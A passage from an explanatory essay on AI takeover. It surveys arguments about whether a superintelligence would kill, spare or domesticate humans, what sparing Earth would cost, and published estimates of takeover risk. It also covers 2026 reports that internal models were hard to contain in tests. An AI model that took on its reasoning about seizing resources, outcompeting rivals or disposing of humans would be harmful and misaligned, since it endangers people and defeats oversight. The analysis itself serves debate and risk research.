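In 1979 there was no evidence that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. *Scientific Eschatology* explains that Dyson therefore had no reason to allow for a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space that would cause such acceleration. In an accelerating universe, nothing beyond a certain horizon can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off faint radiation. The radiation's temperature is about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and it never falls. A mind could cool itself below that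 temperature only by using energy for refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a limited supply of energy allows only a limited number of thoughts. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* finds that hibernation can work if expansion slows down but that no hibernation strategy works with a cosmological constant.

Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that life could not last for ever even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, and every alarm clock uses some power and eventually fails. They also calculate that, setting aside some exotic possibilities, no civilisation could collect an infinite amount of energy in any ever-expanding universe. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his core argument could hold if the minds were analogue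 instead of digital, but his scheme still fails if the acceleration continues.

On present evidence, an agent could try to last for ever but would fail. It could still last for an enormous time, and it might save some resources in case our physics is wrong. An agent that wanted to do as much as possible, rather than exist for as long as possible, would face the more practical problem of when to use its energy.

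### Should a patient machine wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations may already exist but be "aestivating", which means sleeping through a hot season. The idea rests on a principle discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is a constant of nature. Computers can in principle avoid most erasures by running every step reversibly, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and free up memory. The background radiation that fills space is now about three degrees above absolute zero and will reach its minimum in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. By this reckoning, turning the mass of the Earth into energy at that time would pay for about a hundred times as much computation as turning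 the whole observable universe into energy today.

The practical gain would be smaller. At the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Errors also stop becoming rarer below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, because they then come mainly from quantum effects instead of heat. Sandberg and colleagues consider this a more realistic working temperature. The universe would reach it in about 270 billion years, and each unit of energy would then allow about 300 million times as many erasures as it does now.

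A civilisation following this plan would expand early, leave machines to guard its territory, and sleep. It would not experience the wait, and it could let the stars burn, because fusion turns less than a thousandth of a star's mass into energy. Sandberg and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why we see no sign of other civilisations. The explanation works only if, among other things, the civilisation can stop its members from waking early and can defend its territory while it sleeps. They also expect such a civilisation to prevent larger losses, such as gas escaping from galaxies, and astronomers could look for signs of this.

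Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the main calculation leaves out a way to erase bits that takes less energy. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume it must go into the background radiation, which takes less energy as the radiation cools. But a civilisation could put the entropy into anything that is not yet at maximum disorder. Suppose a hot tank and a cold tank could absorb 1,000 more bits of entropy before they reached the same temperature. An ideal engine running on the difference could erase 1,000 bits today, and no more than that in a trillion years. The present universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is full of such differences.

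Waiting would pay only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. The number of bits it could then erase, using matter at temperature *T*ᵣ and background radiation at temperature *T*, would be proportional to

*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*).

If it waited until its matter was ten times as hot as the background instead of twice as hot, it could erase about 22 times as many bits. If it used each tiny drop in temperature immediately, it would gain almost nothing, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters what each one yields. Bennett and colleagues argue that even at this stage it could avoid waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and using that radiation as a new place to put entropy, as long as it had matter left to build with.

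Both sides use simplified models, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the real background radiation may not behave like the unlimited heat sink that both assume. But their main objection does not depend on the distant future, and it removes most of the reason to sleep now. It also makes sleeping a poor explanation for why we see no sign of aliens, because a machine that wanted as much computation as possible would gain nothing by letting starlight escape while it waited. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even cold, inert matter. A patient machine might use its resources slowly, but it would have no reason to delay taking them.

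## What would happen to humans?

Superintelligent machines could take control without killing everyone, and even a machine that wanted the whole universe might leave humans on Earth. Discussions of the danger often blur the difference between extinction and other outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include lesser catastrophes. Comparing humans under machine control to animals under human control doesn't tell us which outcome to expect, because those animals have had very different fates.

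| Fate | Example | Why it happened | Would the same cause apply to humans under machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Great auks | People wanted their meat, oil and feathers, and too few people wanted to save them | Yes, if machines could use our matter, land or sunlight and did not care about us |
| Farming | Cattle | People have no cheaper way to get most meat and milk | Probably only while machines still needed human workers |
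| Neglect | Deep-sea worms | People have little use for the places where they live | Only if machines had no use for the Earth |
| Protection | Mountain gorillas | Some people value them and can afford to protect them | Only if machines, or someone they wanted to please, valued humans |
| Companionship | Dogs | People enjoy their company and bred them to suit human life | Possibly, but machines might alter us to suit them |

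Farming keeps a species numerous only while nothing else does its job better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people still keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful than a cow. A machine that could turn humans' matter into something more useful than humans would have no need to trade with them.

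Species can also share a territory to their mutual benefit. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes gelada monkeys in Ethiopia that let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents, which are easier to catch. Unlike the wolves, though, a superintelligence might build a better version of whatever humans had to offer.

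Conservation usually protects a species rather than each of its members. *Epistle to the Successor* urges a future superintelligence to spare living things because it might later find a use for them, and recreating them would take a lot of resources. Sparing humans for this reason would not require keeping all eight billion alive. *An appeal to AI superintelligence* notes that a few thousand three-toed sloths are enough to conserve the species.

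The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* describes domestication as much more likely than annihilation and predicts that people who work with helpful machines will become dependent on them, somewhat as wolves became dogs. Dogs live safer lives than wolves, but breeders have given some of them faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

### The case for extinction

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we should expect the worst of these fates. MIRI also expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, stresses that using humans is hardly ever the best way for a machine to get something done, and that AI probably won't care about them even slightly. A reviewer in The Argument doubts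 other parts of the case but agrees, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for humans to live happily would be fatal.

In his 2023 post, Soares gives three reasons why an indifferent machine would kill people. Living things contain energy that it could use in addition to the Sun's. If it ignored living things but surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival.

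The energy in living things matters least. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. That energy could help a machine only at the very beginning of its growth.

How much the machine has to fear from rivals depends on how secure it is. In the discussion below the post, Carl Shulman replies that several superintelligent guards for each human would use few resources compared with the energy that keeps the human alive. That seems right for a machine with robots everywhere and no serious opponents. A machine that had only just gained control, or was still fighting for it, would have much more reason to fear what people might build.

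The Sun is the most serious of the three problems, because a machine might want its matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light years. Sunlight will carry away only a tiny part of the energy in that matter, so an agent seeking as much computation as possible might take the Sun apart to use the rest.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

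If the machine only collected sunlight, it could leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and is at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so its share of the sunlight is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

A gap would let out at least this much light. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so for the whole Sun to shine on us, a gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across. It would let out about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's light. Most of that would miss the Earth, though collectors farther out could catch much of it. Keeping people alive without natural sunlight could take far less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 billion watts, or two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing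 food would take more, but still a very small share of that output.

For a machine that meant to settle other galaxies, losing time would probably matter more than losing light. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machine's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Olson's figures for the reachable universe support this. Its radius is now 16.6 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year for every year of delay. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, a machine that waited a year would lose about 3/16.6 billion of the total, or one part in 5.5 billion.

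Yudkowsky answers in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence would need a reason to give up even a small share of its resources. The same share of the $170 billion then owned by the French businessman Bernard Arnault would be $77, but we can't expect Arnault to give $77 to a particular stranger just because he can. An expected-utility maximiser that gave no weight to human survival would not give up even a trillionth of its resources for it. One that valued human survival at more than one part in 5.5 billion of everything else it could achieve would accept a year's delay. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a superintelligence would have a reason that strong to spare humans.

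### Trade, kindness and caution

A superintelligent machine might spare humans in order to trade with them. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the less productive country makes only hot dogs and the other makes mostly buns, which saves the first country five hours of work and the second one hour. But this calculation assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after people invented cars, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, the machine would gain from leaving sunlight to humans only if they used it to make something the machine valued more than anything it could make with the same light, and it would be surprising if they could.

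The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, argues that a machine might instead care about humans slightly. He puts the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the machine's resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. He thinks most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for humanity as a whole) on all sorts of causes, including the fair treatment of fictional characters. He finds it hard to be confident that a machine with messy goals would not care at all about the civilisation that made it.

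Soares thinks making a machine care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He and Yudkowsky add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the machine would also have to care in the right way. People who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could, and a machine that liked humans might similarly change them to suit its taste. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

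These examples are good evidence that slight concern would not guarantee people a good life, but weaker evidence that it would fail to prevent extinction. Most people very much want to live, and a machine with any interest in human wishes could discover this one more easily than almost any other. It could also ask people whether they wanted to be edited. The examples don't show whether training would produce this sort of interest, which depends on the same uncertain process that gives models their other goals.

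Finally, a machine might spare humans out of caution about other powerful agents. It might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans or distrust a machine that had killed its makers. Christiano also imagines someone simulating machines that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and rewarding those that behave kindly. Suppose a machine sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a simulation, and the reward would be worth a thousandth of everything it could gain from the universe. Sparing humans would then be worth a billionth of that total, more than five times the loss from a year's delay.

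The numbers in this example are arbitrary, and a different simulator could reward the opposite behaviour. Soares accepts that a machine might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He adds that this is not usually what people have in mind when they ask why a machine wouldn't leave them alone.

### Growth begins at home

The Earth would be a trivial part of what an expanding machine could own, but the machine would have to start growing here, using the factories and power stations that humans had built. Rapid growth on a planet produces a lot of heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, roughly a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If machines doubled this 12 or 13 times, using nuclear fusion or another source that adds heat, the planet would have to radiate away twice as much heat, and its surface would warm by about 50 degrees Celsius. At one doubling a year,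 this would take less than 13 years.

Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is more important and more plausible than a freezing Earth. A machine could avoid much of this damage by moving its industry into space early. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which is one reason to expect that sparing the Earth would cause only a short delay.

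Even a short delay could seriously weaken a machine with rivals. Suppose two machines have industries of equal size that double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect humans, it will have a third of the combined industry instead of half. The machines' combined loss would be tiny in the long run, but the one that paused could lose a war. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also expects weak machines to be more dangerous than strong ones, because they might need to threaten or kill people to win. Rivalry could therefore make a takeover less likely to succeed but more deadly if it did.

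In his estimates for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that misaligned machines that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He sees about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the machines were impatient or competing. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight concern would prevent mass death from industrial growth. After allowing for stronger motives and for machines that did not want to grow quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth would kill everyone. Deaths during the takeover and machines that actively wanted to kill humans raise his estimate for extinction to about 25%. On average, he expects about half of all people to die.

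Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the list of causes is more useful than the exact percentages. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He doubts that people would let industrial growth kill them without fighting back, unless they lost all their power almost instantly. This is a good objection to the idea that people would slowly die from overheating after an incomplete takeover, but it matters less if the machines already controlled the weapons and factories.

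### Would it be bad for machines to succeed us?

Soares would regard it as an enormous loss if people survived on Earth while machines took the rest of the universe, because he mainly wants the universe to be full of good lives. Shulman objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so telling them that they will almost certainly die would be misleading if the real prospect is survival with a small share of the universe. Soares denies misleading anyone, and doubts that most people would care so little about the wider future if they thought about it.

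Some people would welcome machine successors. Moravec regarded them as humanity's children, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes a similar view. Sutton's talk summary *The future of AI* calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends embracing it with courage and pride. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he warned people against feeling entitled to control the future because they were here first, and said that any change should be voluntary. A takeover against human wishes would not meet that condition, but Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking on another occasion whether it would be "so bad" even if machines killed everyone.

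Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome an outcome, since people may have to accept one they don't think is good. Patel also questioned whether kinship was a good enough reason. If we knew that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing power to them even though they were our descendants.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that whether it would be good for machines to replace humans depends on what the machines are like. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. But they think that if people rush to build the first one, it may not be conscious and probably would not want to fill the universe with conscious beings. In a parable by Soares, a machine burns humanity for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows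 that nobody experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who values a great variety of minds should not give absolute power to one that would prevent the others from existing.

Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that their argument proves too much, because it would also imply that any descendants changed by training or natural selection would lack joy and value, and would kill anything weaker than themselves. He is right that biological descent does not guarantee good values, and humans 10,000 years from now might appal us. But descendants with brains like ours would very probably have feelings, whereas nobody knows which machines would, if any. So someone who thinks conscious experience is what makes a future worthwhile has a reason to worry about machines that applies less to human descendants.

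A third view is that losing control would be bad even if the machines were conscious and kind. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a form of slavery, however well the machines treated us. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. A kind owner has this power over a dog even without using it. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but humans could not challenge or overthrow a superintelligence.

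Sparrow argues that even if developers built a machine that would never want to act against human interests, humans would still depend on its wishes. To be free, they would need a machine that *could* not act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be risky, since its idea of what is good for humans might be wrong.

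Sutton's remark that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons is a partial reply to Sparrow's objection. Many people live under powers they can't effectively challenge, and some might prefer a kind machine to a cruel ruler. But human rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey, and a machine with robots would not need such people. The objection would also apply if machines left the Earth to humans, because people could run their own affairs only as long as the machines controlling the surrounding galaxy let them.

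## How likely do researchers think a takeover and expansion are?

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI takeover from past cases, because there are none. A researcher who puts it at 10% is expressing a degree of belief. Some researchers split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Others give one number for the whole event, and surveys report the median of many such answers. Forecasting tournaments also reward accuracy and let participants compare reasons. A weather forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days can check whether it rained on about 100 of them, but a takeover forecast can't be checked this way because there is only one trial.

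### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in April 2021), a report by Joe Carlsmith, contains the most detailed public estimate. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. He estimates the chance that by 2070 such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

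| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power against human wishes than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
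| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two figures of 40% lower the total most. For the first, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a machine that would never seek power. But developers need only a machine that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. The second reflects that a costly disaster can fall far short of ending human control. A trillion dollars is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and people might respond to damage on that scale by banning or redesigning the systems responsible.

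Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". The lowest figures he found reasonable gave a total of about 1%, and the highest gave about 40%. The range is this wide because differences at each step multiply. Giving every step 46% produces a total just under 1%, while giving every step 85% produces 38%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

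### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

People are usually reluctant to call any future event more than 90% likely, so an argument split into more steps tends to get a lower overall probability. At 90% per step, three steps give 73%, six give 53% and twelve give 28%, even if all three versions describe the same event. To check for this effect, Carlsmith reworked his six-step argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

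A less obvious problem is that the steps may share a cause. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that an argument has three steps. If control is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The true figure is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

almost three times as high. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, the first step would get 50%, the second 82% and the third 89%. But people find it hard to imagine fully how much they would change their minds after learning that the first step had happened, and may raise their estimate of the second only to 60%.

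In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the thing that needs explaining. He argues that we could equally ask what it would take to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If that required four successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of achieving it would be only 41%. A critic in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* similarly complains that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which "seems like an awful lot of confidence".

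These objections show that the method can mislead, but not that the true figure is high. Carlsmith replies that someone who skips the steps may overlook how many things have to go wrong. He also accepts that his total is a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, since machines might seize power even if some of the six steps are false. He would add a percentage point or two for that. The total also leaves out gradual disempowerment by machines that never seek power, and people using obedient machines to rule others.

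### Who holds which position?

Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Their main reason is that developers can't reliably choose a machine's goals, and very few of the goals it might end up with are compatible with human survival. The claim only covers what happens if someone builds it, and MIRI holds that a strong enough political response could prevent the catastrophe. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that people would build superintelligence this way, and a 95% chance of extinction if they did, would put the overall risk at about 48%.

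A second group thinks the risk is substantial but does not regard takeover as the default outcome. MIRI quotes two very different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton. He once said 10% was a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%, though this was his own impression, before he allowed for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. His main reason for concern is that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

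Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, puts more weight on how bad the outcome would be. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and several colleagues give no probability for losing control. They argue that if companies build the general-purpose agents they have announced, some scenarios that endanger humanity's whole future are hard to dismiss. They also argue that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

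*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. That figure includes failures by people, companies and governments as well as failures of the AI itself, so his estimate for a machine takeover alone must be lower. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% excludes most of what people might do with AI, so he may be at least as worried about takeover as Amodei.

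The sceptics reject different parts of the argument. Yann LeCun thinks people will not build machines that want to dominate them. Thorstad gives no probability. He argues that nobody has shown that machines would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and that we have little reason to expect it until someone does. He also lists other ways to resist Carlsmith's conclusion, such as doubting that anyone can build capable enough systems by 2070, or denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad is right that anyone who gives the claim a high probability should give a reason for it, though the claim could be true even if nobody has proved it.

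In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI extinction, because there is no class of similar events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. A good record of forecasting elections or wars also does not show that a forecaster can judge something this rare and unfamiliar. This is a serious objection to treating 5% and 10% as measurements, but it is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the risk, because governments must still decide how much to spend on preventing it, even without an estimate.

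*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how one model that combines four probabilities can produce both extreme estimates of p(doom), a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Setting the first probability at 95% and the others at 80% gives a 73% chance of doom, close to Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%. Setting the first at 50% and the others at 1% gives about 0.01%, close to LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%. The two men's estimates differ by a factor of at least 7,000, though none of the model's inputs differs by more than a factor of 80.

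Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps. One sees AI as a tool people can control, and the other sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried knew the least about such ideas. But people who already worry have more reason to look up the arguments, so the survey doesn't show that learning about them makes people worry.

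### What the surveys found

The table gives the median answer, the one in the middle when all the answers are in order.

| Who answered | What they put a probability on | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| Other researchers in the same survey | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
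| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| The same experts, assuming rapid progress | The same | 10% |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, far above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

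The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought the questions themselves promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 15% of the people invited took part, but respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

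The 2022 tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They spent months exchanging arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about ten, as Kauk (2026) also notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares recent predictions with 18 months of AI progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Predicting AI progress is a different skill from predicting what machines would do with their abilities, so this weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimate because of their records, but doesn't show that the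 specialists' estimate is right.

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large, from any cause, by 2100. These figures are not estimates of takeover, because they would exclude a bloodless takeover and might include a plague that people designed with AI.

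Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem less worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and that AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

Kauk asked 241 language models the first question in the table, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because counting them as extra experts would mostly count the same human opinions again. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

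### How the wording moves the answer

The AI researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but it was 10% when the question named losing control of AI as the cause. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. Different people answered each question, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

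Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give them the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the gap of almost 70 years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues also asked some people for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability of this by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's forecasts and 34 years away in the second's.

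Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey in which researchers could name any concern they liked. They mentioned misinformation, job losses and surveillance far more often than extinction. This is consistent with a median of 5%, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to the survey responded.

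Who is asked can matter more than any of this. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, the organisers asked attendees a version of the general question. The median answer was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also reworded the question to describe AI developing "unimpeded", which rules out intervention by governments or companies.

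To compare estimates, a reader therefore has to check which outcome each one covers, by what date, and whether it assumes that people try to prevent that outcome. If a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20% may agree with someone who puts the chance of extinction from takeover at 5%.

### What changed in late 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reported that its expectations had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but three months later they had changed a great deal. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this amounts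 to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

All of them now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain errors. Their forecast changed a lot after one report, so another report could reverse the change, though simpler extrapolations they tried also gave 2027 or 2028.

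The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants development to pause until methods of control are much better. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control that year. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than either of them.

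Earlier forecasts of AI progress were too slow in at least one field, mathematics. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. An unreleased Claude model proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about three years later.

Faster progress mainly affects the first step of Carlsmith's argument. If we replace his 65% with certainty and keep his other estimates, his total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If we also treat the incentives as certain, since companies are already competing to build agents, it rises to 9.9%. Certainty about both steps would therefore less than double his original estimate. A much higher estimate requires more pessimism about whether developers can make machines safe and whether people would contain the failures. Faster progress could affect those steps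 too, by leaving less time for safety research and for learning from accidents.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want to stop training new models. A year earlier, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted an international report as finding broad agreement that existing AI lacked the abilities needed for humans to lose control of it.

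The people Mills spoke to know more about these models than almost anyone outside the companies, but she does not name them, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. A model that escapes a test environment is also still far from one that could take over the world. Mills's report supports a higher probability for Carlsmith's third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones. Its evidence on the next step is mixed, because it also shows people responding to warnings. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security. But Anthropic also told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", since a company's own staff and computers would still be exposed to it.

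### Estimates of expansion

Researchers have published far fewer probabilities for expansion than for takeover. None of the surveys above included a question about expansion, and Carlsmith's six steps end with humanity losing power on Earth. The closest figures, such as those from the model of grabby civilisations, are about other species rather than machines from Earth.

We can still see which assumptions such an estimate would depend on. Let *T* be the chance of a takeover, and *H* the chance that superintelligent machines come to exist without one, either under human control or because people willingly hand control to them. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that an expansion follows in each case if it is physically possible, and *f* the chance that it is. Ignoring expansion without superintelligence, the probability of expansion is

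*f* × (*T* × *a* + *H* × *b*).

The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on a 90% chance that self-replicating probes can work and a 90% chance that superintelligence will eventually exist, so *H* is 90% minus *T*.

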